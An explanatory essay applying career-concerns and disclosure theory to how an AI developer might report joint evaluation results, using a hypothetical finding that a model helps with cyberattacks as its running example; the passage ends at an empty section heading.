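# Career Concerns and Partial Disclosure of Team Results: How an AI Developer Should Report Joint Evaluations

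## Careers, reputation and joint evaluation results

Career concerns are the incentive to perform well now because others will infer one's ability from the result and reward it later. Since about 1980, economists have studied career concerns, mostly in managers, and disclosure, which is what people with private information choose to reveal. Both subjects apply when a team produces a result and someone has to decide whether outsiders will see it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face that decision when they test a model before release.

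Suppose one team at an AI developer trains a new model, and a separate evaluation team finds that it will give working help with a cyberattack. The finding makes the evaluators look skilled and the trainers look careless. This is a joint evaluation, which means a test of an AI system to which several people, teams, organisations or AI agents contributed, and whose result reflects on all of them. A result's reputational value is what it is worth, once seen, to one member's reputation. Here it is high for the evaluators and low for the trainers. The company can publish everything, publish the finding without naming either team, tell only a regulator, or keep quiet. The observer is anyone who forms beliefs about the two teams from that choice, such as a future employer, a regulator or the public. Staff who know the company's disclosure habits will take them into account when they decide how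 carefully to train models and how hard to look for faults.

### Effort as an attempt to shift an estimate

The economist Bengt Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, set out the standard model of career concerns in a paper that first appeared in 1982. It examines a claim by another economist, Eugene Fama, that managers often need no performance contract because their reputation in the labour market gives them reason enough to work. In the model, employers pay a worker in advance, at a wage equal to the output they expect. Nothing ties that wage to the result. In each period

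output = ability + effort + luck.

Employers see the worker's output but not the ability, effort and luck that produced it. Nobody, including the worker, knows the worker's ability, and everyone starts with the same beliefs about it. Ability and luck both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, and luck averages zero. Each additional unit of effort is harder for the worker than the one before.

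The worker would make no effort if the job ended after one wage, since that wage is paid in advance, or if everyone already knew the worker's ability. The worker makes an effort only because a good result today raises employers' estimate of that ability, and with it the next wage.

The simplest version has one period of work followed by one wage that depends on it. Employers expect a certain effort, and they subtract it from the output they see. What remains is ability plus luck. Some of any pleasant surprise may be luck, so they credit only part of it to ability, and Bayes' rule (the formula for updating beliefs on evidence) gives the size of that part:

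weight = var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(luck)).

Here var stands for variance, which measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. The new estimate of ability equals the old estimate plus this weight times the surprise. One extra unit of effort adds one unit to output, so it raises the next wage by the weight. The worker therefore adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as the weight. For effort to be efficient, the worker would have to continue until one more unit cost 1, the amount it adds to output.

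Suppose ability has variance 1 and luck has variance 4. The weight is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, a fifth of the incentive that efficiency requires. If effort costs half its square, the worker supplies 0.2 units of effort, while the efficient amount is 1.

Employers can work this out too, so they expect effort of 0.2, deduct it, and end up with an unbiased estimate of ability. The worker would still be worse off dropping effort to zero, which would save 0.02 in effort costs but reduce expected pay by 0.04, because employers would go on deducting 0.2. Holmström compares the worker's position to a rat race.

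Incentives weaken as a track record grows. Each result makes the estimate of ability more precise, so the next result changes it less. With the same variances, the weight on a single new result falls from 0.2 for the first to 0.1 for the sixth and 0.05 for the sixteenth. In a long career, an early success counts towards every later wage, and Holmström finds that newcomers may even work harder than is efficient. But as long as ability stays fixed, effort eventually falls towards zero.

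The motive survives if ability itself keeps changing, because old results then go stale. Holmström shows that effort settles at a level where the cost of one more unit equals

β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ).

β is the value today of one unit of pay next period, and μ is the weight employers give to the worker's established reputation as against the latest result. With β at 0.9 and μ at 0.8, the incentive is about 0.64. If ability changes faster, so that μ falls to 0.5, it rises to about 0.82. It reaches 1, the efficient level and Fama's conclusion, only when the worker values future pay as highly as present pay. Even that needs a worker who does not mind risk and an output that is a simple sum of its parts. So reputation can motivate people well under some conditions, and Fama's general claim fails.

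### What people put to the test

Career concerns also affect which projects people are willing to start. Holmström considers a manager who alone knows which investments are available and can propose one or none. Suppose the manager has a 50% chance of being talented, and that projects succeed 80% of the time under talented managers and 40% of the time under others. A success then raises the estimated chance that the manager is talented to two thirds, and a failure lowers it to one quarter. The project has a 60% chance of success, so the average estimate afterward is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5, the same as before the project.

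The test therefore exposes the manager's reputation to risk without improving it on average. A manager who dislikes risk would rather report that there was nothing worth proposing, and nobody can show otherwise. Holmström notes that managers may still welcome the test if their pay rises steeply with perceived talent or if they think the market undervalues them. Still, an AI training team that expects little benefit and some danger from a revealing test has a similar reason to find that the test was not worth running.

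### Verifiable evidence and unravelling

In Holmström's model, a manager can hide a good project but cannot invent one, because a proposal comes with proof. Holmström also gives an example in which managers cannot prove how promising a project is, and even those who are indifferent to risk propose nothing. Theories of disclosure therefore begin with verifiable evidence, which is information that its holder can hide but cannot fake.

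*Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey of the field by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), illustrates the idea with piano playing. Someone who can play can prove it by performing a sonata. Someone who can't play can only bang on the keys, which proves nothing because a pianist could do that too. AI tests have the same asymmetry. A log of a model helping with a cyberattack proves that the model can do so, but no log of a refusal proves that it never will.

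In a classic result, people with verifiable evidence reveal it even when no law requires them to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller of apples whose boxes hold anywhere from 0 to 100. The seller may stay silent or make a vague statement, but may not lie. A buyer who hears nothing can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have promised at least three. For the same reason, a promise of at least six must mean exactly six. The argument applies to statements a third party can check, such as a count of fruit, but not to a promise that the product will make the buyer happy.

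The reasoning is easiest to follow in rounds. Suppose the training team holds a test result worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 to its reputation, each equally likely, and the observer knows the team has a result.

1. If every team stayed silent, the observer would expect the average, 1.5. Teams with a 2 or a 3 do better by publishing.
2. Silence now comes only from teams with a 0 or a 1, so the observer expects 0.5. Teams with a 1 publish.
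3. Only teams with a 0 are left, and the observer reads silence as 0.

Unravelling is the process in which observers read silence as bad news until everyone with verifiable evidence discloses it. The silence belief at each round is the reputational value that the observer expects a member to have after the team publishes nothing, and a low value amounts to blame.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to disclose everything. If AI developers were in this position, a law against false statements would make a law compelling disclosure unnecessary.

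Unravelling may well not happen here, because it depends on several conditions. One is that the observer responds to every improvement in the news. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe an employer who can only hire or reject, and who would hire the average applicant. Applicants who say nothing get the job, so the best of them gain nothing by proving their quality. A regulator who can only allow or block a release, and who is content with the average model, would let developers stay silent in the same way. If showing evidence is expensive, only those with enough to gain will show it. Observers also need time to read the evidence. When Milgrom's buyer can take in only a few of the available facts, the salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown.

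### When observers cannot tell whether evidence exists

Milgrom pointed out that the model also assumes the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which real buyers usually cannot do. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors do not know whether the manager has anything to disclose. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, corrected Dye's analysis and studied the partial disclosure that results from this uncertainty.

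Take the training team again, and let its reputational value be 1 if the model is sound and 0 if it is dangerous, with even odds. There is an 80% chance that a conclusive test exists. A team with a good result publishes it. That leaves two kinds of silence:

- In 20% of cases no test exists. Half of these models are sound, which makes 10% of all cases.
- In 40% of cases a test exists, shows danger, and stays in the drawer.

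Silence therefore occurs 60% of the time. Silence with a sound model occurs 10% of the time, so the belief that the model is sound, given silence, is 0.1/0.6 = 1/6.

Unravelling stops this time because teams with a bad result have no reason to publish it. Observers would rate them at 0 if they published and rate them at 1/6 if they stay silent. This hurts teams that had no test. Their models are sound half the time, but they are also rated at 1/6 because observers can't distinguish them from teams hiding a bad result.

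The less certain the observer is that evidence exists, the safer it is to hide it. If the observer sees a 50% chance that evidence exists, the silence belief rises to 1/3. At 100% it falls to 0 and unravelling returns. Under the general rule stated by Ben-Porath and colleagues, the silence belief must equal the average value among those who have no evidence and those whose evidence is worse than the silence belief itself. Exactly one number satisfies this rule. The rule also suggests a practical step, which is to tell observers which tests a company ran. They can then draw a harsher conclusion from a missing result, even without seeing any results.

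The freedom to hide bad results changes behaviour before there are any results. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a manager who cares only about the near-term share price and chooses between two projects. One is worth 4 for certain, and the other is worth 6 or 0 with even odds, for an average of 3. If investors expect the safe project, they will price the shares at 4 when the manager discloses nothing. A manager who secretly picks the risky project can then publish a 6 and hide a 0. With an 80% chance of having evidence of the result, that manager can expect a price of 4.8, so investors cannot go on expecting the safe choice. Disclosure rules determine whether a manager protecting a reputation leans towards caution or risk. Holmström's cautious manager avoids a revealing project because its failure will become known, while a manager who can hide failures is drawn to gambles.

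Dye's reasoning concerns a single person who holds the evidence. When a team stays silent, the observer also does not know which members wanted silence. *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (Onuchic and Ramos, 2023) analyses this problem.

### Three ways to disclose in part, and two reasons to report

Partial disclosure is any policy under which observers see less than the team knows. Its three forms affect the two teams in the cyberattack case differently.

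The company may leave some results, such as the cyberattack finding, out of the report it releases with the model. Outsiders then have to judge both the model and the people from the absence of those results. Dye's disclosure model describes this situation.

The developer may instead show each observer only part of the record, for example by giving the regulator the full test logs and the public a summary. *Motivational and informational financial ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2025) mentions a similar range of choices for private companies' audits, which may stay confidential, go to selected investors or become public. Observers can then form different estimates of a team, and a member's career depends on which observer does the hiring.

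The developer may instead publish results without saying who did what. The public then learns that the model helps with cyberattacks, but a future employer doesn't learn who trained it or who caught the fault. The employer can only adjust its opinion of the group.

Whether any of these is a good idea depends on how much the company wants its reports to motivate contributors and how much it wants them to inform outsiders. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) observe that performance ratings do both, and work out which rating would draw the most effort from a worker with career concerns.

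In the one-period model, more careful testing serves both aims. If it cuts the variance of luck from 4 to 1, employers can estimate ability better and the weight they put on output rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so the worker tries harder. The aims would conflict if the company could publish a direct and perfect measure of each person's ability. Employers would then be fully informed and would ignore the output, so effort would earn nothing. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, find more generally that better information can either raise or lower the incentive for effort.

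Chaigneau and Sahuguet show how the conflict can arise in a market for ratings. In their model, a company insider works to raise the firm's value and may have to sell shares early. An agency builds a rating from two signals, one about the insider's effort and one about the firm's underlying quality. Investors will pay only for news about quality, since they can already predict the effort, just as Holmström's employers predict 0.2. A rating built for investors is the most informative one available but induces the least effort. A rating that motivates the insider has to combine the two signals, because investors would ignore a rating of effort alone and the share price would not respond.

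The comparison with AI developers is imperfect in one important way. In all these models, outsiders want to know how good the worker or the firm is. The public and regulators have a more urgent interest in the AI system, and may care little about which employee deserves the credit. An anonymous report of the cyberattack finding would tell them about the danger while leaving both teams' employers uncertain about how good each team is. Withholding the finding would also protect the trainers' reputation, but people exposed to the model would then know no more about the danger than the employers do.

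## Theory: combined and separate performance reports

Before people begin work, an AI developer can commit to how it will report on what they do. This commitment affects how hard they try, and a less detailed report sometimes makes them try harder. *The economics of career concerns, part I* illustrates this with a school that can publish either exam grades or only the names of those who passed.

In a simple example, a student's grade is talent plus effort, with no luck. Talent is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5, and neither the student nor employers know which. Effort is 0 or 1, and an effort of 1 costs the student 0.5. Employers pay a wage equal to the talent they expect the student to have.

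If the school publishes grades, a student gains at most 1/3 on average by working hard. Employers who expect no effort would mistake a hard-working student of talent 0 for one of talent 1. But a student of talent 1 who works gets a 2, which employers would not mistake for a 5. Since 1/3 is less than 0.5, students do not work.

Now suppose the school reports only a pass, for a grade of 1 or more, or a fail. If employers expected no effort, they would take a pass to mean a talent of 1 or 5, which averages 3. A student could then raise expected pay from 2 to 3 by working, so employers could not keep expecting students to slack. Once employers expect everyone to work, a pass earns a student 2, the average talent. A student who slacks has a one-in-three chance of failing and being taken for a 0, which lowers expected pay by 2/3. So everyone works and passes, and employers learn nothing about who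 is talented.

The example depends on an unusual distribution of talent. With the normal distributions in Holmström's model, publishing a person's exact result elicits at least as much effort as publishing a less precise version of it. In that model, a combined report can elicit more effort only by mixing the person's result with something else, such as a colleague's result.

### A colleague's result in one's own rating

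Yildirim (2024), in *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns*, works out when that mixture helps. Suppose a company employs two evaluators. A tests models for help with cyberattacks, and B tests them for help with biological weapons. Each evaluator's output is ability plus effort plus luck, as in Holmström's formula, and nobody knows either ability. The two abilities are correlated, perhaps because A and B had the same training or passed the same hiring process, but their luck is independent. The company pays fixed wages, wants the highest total output, and promises to give employers a rating of each person:

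rating of A = A's output + λ × B's output.

B's success raises A's rating if λ is positive and lowers it if λ is negative. B's rating has its own λ. We assume for now that A and B will look for jobs in different industries, so A's future employers see only A's rating.

Those employers compare the rating with what they expected and credit part of any surprise to A's ability. A therefore adds effort until the cost of one more unit equals

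(a + λc) / (a + v + 2λc + λ²(b + v)).

Here a and b are the variances of A's and B's abilities, v is the variance of luck, and c is the covariance of the two abilities (their correlation times both standard deviations). The numerator measures how closely the rating follows A's ability, and the denominator is the rating's total variance.

If the ability variances are 1, the luck variance is 4, and the abilities are identical, then c is also 1 and the incentive is (1 + λ) / (5 + 2λ + 5λ²), compared with an efficient level of 1.

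| What A's employers see | λ | Incentive for A |
|---|---|---|
| Both outputs, with names | none | 0.167 |
| A's output only | 0 | 0.200 |
| The best rating | 0.26 | 0.215 |
| The team total | 1 | 0.167 |
| A's output minus B's | −1 | 0 |

Employers who see both outputs have two readings of the same ability, so they rely less on each. One unit of effort by A raises A's and B's reputations by 0.167 each, but A has no reason to care about the benefit to B. Any extra evidence about ability that a person's own effort cannot change weakens the incentive in the same way, according to *The economics of career concerns, part I*. The company can restore the incentive to 0.200 through partial disclosure, showing each employer only its own candidate's record. As Yildirim notes, Meyer and Vickers concluded in 1997 that career concerns favour judging people individually when their talents are similar.

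A rating that includes a little of B's output does even better. Raising λ from 0 to 0.26 increases the formula's numerator by 26% but its denominator by only about 18%. Raising λ from 0 to 1 doubles the numerator but makes the denominator 2.4 times as large.

Subtracting all of B's output cancels the evaluators' identical abilities and leaves only luck, so neither evaluator has a reason to work. This conflicts with the usual advice on pay contracts, which is to compare workers so that shared circumstances drop out. Here the comparison removes the evaluators' shared ability, which they hope to demonstrate.

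The best rating is still only a modest improvement, from 0.200 to 0.215.

### When to reward a colleague's success and when to penalise it

Adding a small share of B's output raises the numerator of the formula by λc and the denominator by 2λc. This increases the fraction only if the denominator was already more than twice the numerator, which means luck varies more than A's ability does. The best rating therefore rewards a person for a colleague's success when employers already know the person's ability fairly well, and penalises the person for it when employers know little about that ability.

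Suppose A is a veteran whose ability has a variance of only 0.04, and B is a newcomer whose ability has a variance of 1. Their abilities are perfectly correlated, and luck still has a variance of 4. If A's rating depended on A's output alone, the incentive would be 0.01, because one more result would hardly change anyone's opinion of A. The best λ is about 0.71, which raises the incentive to 0.027. B's output reflects a related ability that employers know less about, so they attribute more of any surprise in the combined rating to ability.

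A company may need to count a colleague's output in one person's favor and against the other. In one of Yildirim's examples, luck has a variance of 1, the two people's abilities have variances of 0.25 and 2.25, and the correlation between their abilities is 0.5. The company should add 16% of the colleague's output to the rating of the person whose ability is known more precisely, and subtract 8% of the colleague's output from the other person's rating.

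The best λ also depends on the quality of the tests. If both ability variances are 1 and more careful testing cuts the variance of luck from 4 to 1, the best λ is zero. If the variance of luck falls to 0.25, the best λ is about −0.37, and the incentive is 0.92, compared with 0.80 from A's output alone.

Comparing evaluators is also more useful when they share luck. Two evaluators who use the same faulty software will tend to do badly together, and subtracting some of B's output removes part of that common error from A's rating. In the original case, a correlation of 0.5 between A's luck and B's changes the best λ from 0.26 to −0.11. So the company has to know whether its evaluators' results move together because of similar skill or a common fault in the tests.

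Yildirim points out that the US government forbids its agencies from grading employees on a curve and Microsoft stopped ranking its staff against one another in 2013. These examples are weak evidence for the model because the government's reasons include morale and biased ratings, which the model leaves out.

### Ratings that become public

These ratings work only if A's employers never see B's rating. For example, the company might rate A at A's output plus 0.26 of B's output, and rate B at B's output plus 0.26 of A's. An employer who sees both ratings can subtract 0.26 of B's rating from A's rating, which cancels B's output and leaves 0.93 of A's. The employer can then work out both outputs, and the incentive falls back to 0.167.

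The company can prevent this only by giving both people the same rating, or by making one rating a fixed multiple of the other. A public rating that improves on full disclosure must also reward each person for the other's success. If the shared rating set them against each other, at least one of them would be penalized so heavily for the colleague's success that the rating would be a poor measure of that person's own ability, and that person would stop trying.

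For two equally well-known evaluators, the best shared rating is the plain total of their outputs. Publishing it is partial disclosure because the company doesn't say who did what. If the evaluators have identical abilities, the total gives 0.167, the same as publishing both outputs with names. If their abilities have a correlation of 0.5, the total does worse, giving 0.136 compared with 0.192 for named outputs.

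Yildirim finds that shared ratings can beat full disclosure if one person is better known than the other, their abilities are very similar, and the cost of extra effort rises steeply enough. In the example, total effort rises by about 1.5%. When effort costs are quadratic, as in the cases worked here, no shared rating beats full disclosure, and adding random errors to hide individual outputs makes things worse. So if A and B might apply for the same jobs, the company has little reason under this model to publish anonymous totals.

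*The Benefits of Aggregate Performance Metrics in the Presence of Career Concerns* (Arya and Mittendorf, 2011) argues that combined measures can be more useful than separate ones when results differ in how much they depend on skill and effort. Suppose one result is an evaluator's ability plus luck and another is the same evaluator's effort plus luck, where ability has a variance of 1 and luck has a variance of 4 in each result. Employers who see the results separately learn nothing about ability from the second, since they already expect the effort, so the evaluator has no career incentive to exert it. Employers who see only the sum cannot tell extra effort from ability, so the incentive is 1/(1 + 8) = 0.111. Chaigneau and Sahuguet's rating for company insiders works in the same way.

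### Named contributors and sabotage

Yildirim's evaluators work on separate projects and cannot affect each other's results. Koch and Morgenstern (2005), in *From Team Spirit to Jealousy*, argue that naming contributors is risky in a real team because members can affect each other's results.

In the model, two people each do half of a project. Each knows privately whether they are talented. A talented person who makes an effort may discover a new method for their half, and everyone else uses the routine one. A new method works only if the colleague helps fit the two halves together, and each new method that works raises the project's chance of success. Afterwards, employers pay each person according to the probability that they are talented.

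Suppose half of all people are talented and that effort gives a talented person a 50% chance of finding a new method. The project always succeeds with two new methods, half the time with one, and a quarter of the time with none. The table gives the highest effort cost that talented people will accept, as a share of the pay gap between people known to be talented and those known to be ordinary.

| What employers see | Highest effort cost | Colleagues cooperate? |
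|---|---|---|
| Whether the project succeeded | 3% | Yes |
| Success and the methods used, without names | 17% | Yes |
| Success and who used which method | 7% | Only if both have a new method |

Information about the methods helps because a new method proves talent, while success may be luck. If the report doesn't name who came up with a new method, both people share the credit for it, so neither gains by blocking the other's ideas.

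When the report gives names, a person who is alone in using the routine method looks bad. Employers may put the chance that this person is talented as low as one in three. If both people use the routine method, employers put the chance at 47% for each, because either one may have had a good idea that the other blocked. A person without an idea therefore does better by refusing to cooperate, which Koch and Morgenstern compare to hiding behind a smokescreen. At least one member has a new method in seven teams out of sixteen, but a team uses a new method only when both members have one, which happens in one team out of sixteen.

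If sabotage were impossible, named records would have the strongest effect in this example, and talented people would accept an effort cost of 33%. The argument against names therefore depends on how likely sabotage is, and the model needs an extra assumption to predict that. If employers believed that everyone cooperates, they would judge each person on his or her own method, and someone without an idea would neither gain nor lose by blocking a colleague. Koch and Morgenstern assume that people in this position refuse to cooperate, as they would if cooperation took even slight trouble.

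The result can change when team members also share a payment for success. They may then cooperate even with names on the record, in which case named records give the strongest incentives. But they may still sabotage each other if reputation is worth enough compared with the payment. Koch and Morgenstern add that even a small chance of colleagues failing to work together for some unrelated reason makes cooperation fragile.

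An employer can also pay people to cooperate by compensating anyone whose colleague is the only one to innovate. In the example, if the employer expects sabotage without such payments, anonymous records are better when effort costs less than about 18% of the pay gap. Above that, it is better to name contributors and pay for cooperation. Koch and Morgenstern (2010), in *Coordination under the Shadow of Career Concerns*, later applied the argument to innovation in firms, where career concerns encourage people to develop ideas but can stop them from coordinating voluntarily.

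*Career Concerns in Teams* (Auriol, Friebel and Pechlivanos, 2000) finds a different cause of sabotage. In its model, everyone can see individual outputs, people can help their colleagues, and part of each person's pay depends on colleagues' output. The incentive to sabotage arises when the employer cannot commit to future salaries. If a colleague does well this year, the employer expects everyone's team-based pay to be larger next year and cuts fixed wages to match. Suppose a worker will receive half a unit of pay for each unit a colleague produces next year, and the employer attributes a fifth of any surprise in output to ability. Raising the colleague's output by one unit this year then costs the helper 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 units of fixed wages next year.

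The employer can offset this by making more of this year's pay depend on the team. The problem also disappears if the team is temporary, because a former colleague's reputation no longer affects the helper's pay. Splitting up teams would not prevent the sabotage in Koch and Morgenstern's model, because the two people in it already never work together again.

*Team Production, Endogenous Learning about Abilities and Career Concerns* (2020) models a worker whose ability and effort both affect how well colleagues perform. The wish to influence employers' beliefs can lead the worker either to help colleagues or to sabotage them.

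For a joint evaluation, an anonymous record of methods would describe each test and its result in full but leave out who ran it.

### Feedback on middling and extreme results

Reports also go to the people whose work they describe. Hansen (2010), in *The Benefits of Limited Feedback in Organizations*, asks how much a firm should tell a worker halfway through a job. The worker is employed for two periods, and only the firm sees the output. Afterwards, the firm keeps the worker if it estimates their ability to be above a certain standard, and it pays everyone it keeps the same higher wage.

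Feedback makes effort in the second period vary more. Workers who learn that they are close to the standard try hardest, while those far above or below it try less because effort is unlikely to change the outcome. Varying effort has a higher average disutility than steady effort at the same average level. If the disutility of effort is half its square, a steady effort of 0.2 has a disutility of 0.02, while an equal chance of 0.1 or 0.3 has an average disutility of 0.025.

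But the prospect of good news can raise effort in the first period. When a worker knows they are safely above the standard, the firm expects them to relax, so it credits more of their later output to ability. A better first result therefore improves the worker's reputation directly and lowers the effort the firm will expect later. The prospect of bad news can lower first-period effort, because a worker who will learn that they are below the standard gains by doing slightly worse, since the firm will then expect less effort from them.

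If effort would otherwise be too low, the best policy is to reveal a range of moderately good results exactly and give one vague message for all others, whether very good, borderline or poor. A firm that cared only about effort would reveal every result above the standard, which is more disclosure than is efficient once the worker's costs are counted.

Hansen shows ratings from a service firm in which half the staff received the second-best of five grades and only 1% received either of the two worst. This pattern fits a firm deliberately leaving out detail. But managers who overrate weak staff would produce a similar pattern, and the model does not allow for overstated ratings.

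In Hansen's main model, outside employers see none of the output, and the firm partially discloses it only to the worker. The model therefore supports, at most, giving an evaluator vague private feedback about their best and worst work. It gives no reason to omit an extreme finding about an AI system, such as its ability to help with a cyberattack, from a public report.

### The promise behind the report

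Yildirim and Hansen both assume an organisation that announces its policy in advance and keeps to it. Yildirim's company commits publicly to each λ and cannot misreport anyone's output. Hansen's firm can be vague but cannot lie, even though it could get the most effort by telling every worker that they are exactly at the standard.

Yildirim suggests that an organisation could make its promise credible by leaving ratings to a personnel department with clear guidelines. The company in that model has little reason to break its promise, because once the work is done it does not care what employers think of its staff. An AI developer would find it harder to make its promise credible, because a report on its evaluators' findings is also a report on its product, so a bad result gives it a reason to change the reporting format afterwards.

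In the model, staff would choose a different policy from the company, which also cares about output. As in Holmström's model, employers allow for the effort they expect, so no policy improves anyone's reputation on average. Staff therefore prefer policies under which they work less. In the two-evaluator case, they prefer having both outputs published with names, which costs each of them 0.014 in effort, to receiving the best rating, which costs each of them 0.023. This preference holds only if they choose before they know how the work will turn out. Staff who vote on whether to disclose a result they have already seen will also consider how it affects their own reputations.

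## Theory: when a team decides what to disclose

Onuchic and Ramos study teams whose members see a finished result and then decide together whether to disclose it to outsiders. In their model, the members cannot lie about the result, and the observer knows they have one. A single person in that position would disclose every result, because of unravelling. A team often will not, because the observer cannot tell which member wanted to stay silent. The full proofs are in a December 2023 working paper. Their April 2024 slides repeat the main results but renumber some of them, so Theorem 2 in the paper is Theorem 3 in the slides.

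### Results, rules and beliefs

A team result in this model is a list of numbers, each giving one member's reputational value. Everyone, including the observer, knows how likely each possible list is.

All the members see the actual result, and each recommends either publishing or withholding it. A disclosure rule turns these recommendations into a decision. Any rule is allowed if the team follows a unanimous recommendation, and if one more vote for publishing never makes publication less likely. Three rules are especially simple:

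- Under the unilateral rule, any one member can have the result published.
- Under the consensus rule, the team publishes only if every member agrees.
- Under the leader rule, one member's recommendation decides.

US Senate committees have written rules of this kind. Onuchic and Ramos report that in 2017–18 either the chairman or the vice-chairman of the ethics committee could release its reports. The commerce committee required both its chairman and its senior minority member to authorise broadcasts of hearings. The committee on aging needed majority approval to print its findings.

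If the team publishes, each member receives their own value. If it stays silent, each member receives their silence belief, which is that member's average value across all the results the team would have withheld. Members care only about what they themselves receive, not about their colleagues' reputations or any harm silence might do to the public.

An equilibrium must meet three conditions. First, each member makes a recommendation as if their own vote would decide the outcome, favoring publication when their value is above their silence belief and withholding when it is below. Second, each member's recommendation depends only on their own value. Third, the silence beliefs match the results that the team actually withholds.

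Without the first condition, everyone under a consensus rule could vote against publishing every result simply because everyone else was doing so and no single vote would change the decision. The second condition matters only when a member is indifferent, when it stops them from breaking the tie in a colleague's favour.

### One example under three rules

Suppose the members are an AI developer's training team and its evaluation team. A result is worth 0 or 1 to each team, with equal probability, and the two values are independent. The four possible results therefore each have a probability of one quarter. The cyberattack finding is worth 0 to the training team and 1 to the evaluation team, written (0, 1).

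| Disclosure rule | Results the team withholds | Silence belief, trainers | Silence belief, evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Consensus | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Trainers lead | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 |

We can check the consensus row by assuming that both silence beliefs are 1/3. A team with a 1 then votes to publish, because 1 is more than 1/3, and a team with a 0 votes against. Only (1, 1) gets both votes, so silence covers the other three results, which are equally likely. Each team has a 1 in just one of them, so its average after silence is 1/3, as assumed.

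Under the unilateral rule, a team with a 1 publishes even if the other team objects. A team with a 0 is indifferent if its silence belief is also 0, and we can assume it votes against publishing. Then only (0, 0) goes unpublished, which makes both silence beliefs 0. Onuchic and Ramos count this as full disclosure, because the observer can work out the result from the silence.

If the trainers lead, they publish when they have a 1 and withhold when they have a 0. Silence therefore proves that the trainers have a 0, but it carries no information about the evaluators, so the belief about them after silence is still 1/2, as it was before the test.

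The leader case is fragile because trainers with a 0 gain nothing from withholding. If they cared even slightly about the evaluators, they would publish (0, 1) and withhold only (0, 0). The observer's belief about the evaluators after silence would then fall to 0, and the observer would again know both results. Under the consensus rule, caring slightly about the other team changes nothing, because a team with a 0 gains 1/3 from silence.

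The public therefore learns of the cyberattack finding under the unilateral rule or if the evaluators lead, but not under the consensus rule or if the trainers lead and have no such goodwill.

Withholding only shifts reputation from members who did well to members who did badly. Under the consensus rule, each team is rated 1 a quarter of the time and 1/3 the rest of the time, so its average rating is still 1/2.

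### Why unravelling stops

When a single team held a result worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 and stayed silent, unravelling lowered observers' estimate of that result from 1.5 to 0.5 and then to 0. Now suppose that the trainers and the evaluators each independently have a value from 0 to 3 and decide by consensus whether to disclose.

1. If they always stayed silent, each silence belief would be 1.5. Teams with a 2 or a 3 would prefer to publish, and both teams would agree to it in 4 of the 16 possible results.
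2. Silence now covers the other 12 results, and each silence belief falls to 14/12, or about 1.17. A team with a 1 still prefers silence, so nobody changes their vote.

The process ends after one round because the withheld results include some in which the trainers have a 3 but the evaluators blocked publication, and those high values raise the trainers' average across the withheld results. A single holder of evidence withholds only the results it wants to withhold, so there are no blocked high values to raise the average.

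A colleague's veto has the same effect as the missing test in Dye's model, because it provides a reason for silence other than a bad result. In the example with values of 0 and 1, the evaluators agree to publish half the time, which puts the trainers in the same position as someone who has evidence half the time. The silence belief about the trainers, meaning the value others expect them to have when nothing is published, is 1/3 in both cases.

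Theorem 1 of Onuchic and Ramos generalises this in three parts. The first is that full disclosure is an equilibrium under any rule the team uses to decide what to disclose. If the observer would respond to silence by assuming the worst about every member, no member can gain from withholding results. The team then publishes everything, so the observer never sees a silence that could contradict this assumption.

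The second part is that, in any equilibrium without full disclosure, the silence belief for a member who can publish alone is the lowest value that member could have. If it were higher, the member would publish every result worth more than the silence belief. The withheld results would then all be worth that much or less, and some strictly less, so their average would be below the silence belief. This is a contradiction, because the silence belief must equal that average.

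The third part is that there is an equilibrium without full disclosure in which every member who cannot publish alone has a silence belief above the minimum. When all the other members have their worst values, they can keep the result hidden, at least some of the time, however good it is for the remaining member, so silence is always consistent with good news about that member. To show that suitable beliefs exist, Onuchic and Ramos use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that some guess about beliefs will reproduce itself.

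Together, the three parts mean that full disclosure is the only possible outcome if every member can publish alone. If any member cannot, full disclosure is one of several possible outcomes.

The rule may not determine how much the public learns. In the example with values from 0 to 3, the consensus rule has another equilibrium, in which each silence belief is 6/7 and the team publishes whenever both values are at least 1. The same two teams under the same rule could therefore publish 4, 9 or all 16 results, depending on what the observer expects. The simpler example has no such range, because Onuchic and Ramos show that a symmetric team with only two possible values has at most one equilibrium that involves withholding.

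### Shared interests and side payments

The members also need to disagree sometimes. If their values are perfectly correlated, so that whatever is good for one is equally good for the others, the team behaves like one person and discloses everything under any rule (Onuchic and Ramos, Observation 1).

The two-team example shows how the effect fades. If r is the correlation between the trainers' value and the evaluators' value, each silence belief under the consensus rule is

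(1 − r) / (3 − r).

The silence belief is 1/3 when r is 0, 0.2 when r is 0.5, and about 0.05 when r is 0.9. When r is 0.9, the teams stay silent slightly more than half the time, but the observer is rarely wrong to conclude that both did badly. When r is −0.5, the silence belief rises to 0.43. The consensus rule therefore protects reputations best when results that help one team tend to hurt the other, as with the cyberattack finding.

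The members' inability to compensate each other also matters. When the result is (0, 1), silence under the consensus rule leaves the trainers 1/3 better off and the evaluators 2/3 worse off. If the evaluators could pay the trainers 1/2 to agree to publication, each team would get 1/2 instead of 1/3. The teams would then withhold only (0, 0), so silence would reveal that result. Onuchic and Ramos intend the disclosure rule to summarise the team's internal discussion, so a team that can make such bargains in effect has a different rule. An employer might provide the compensation itself, for example by protecting the trainers' pay when a finding embarrasses them.

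### More power to publish, more blame for silence

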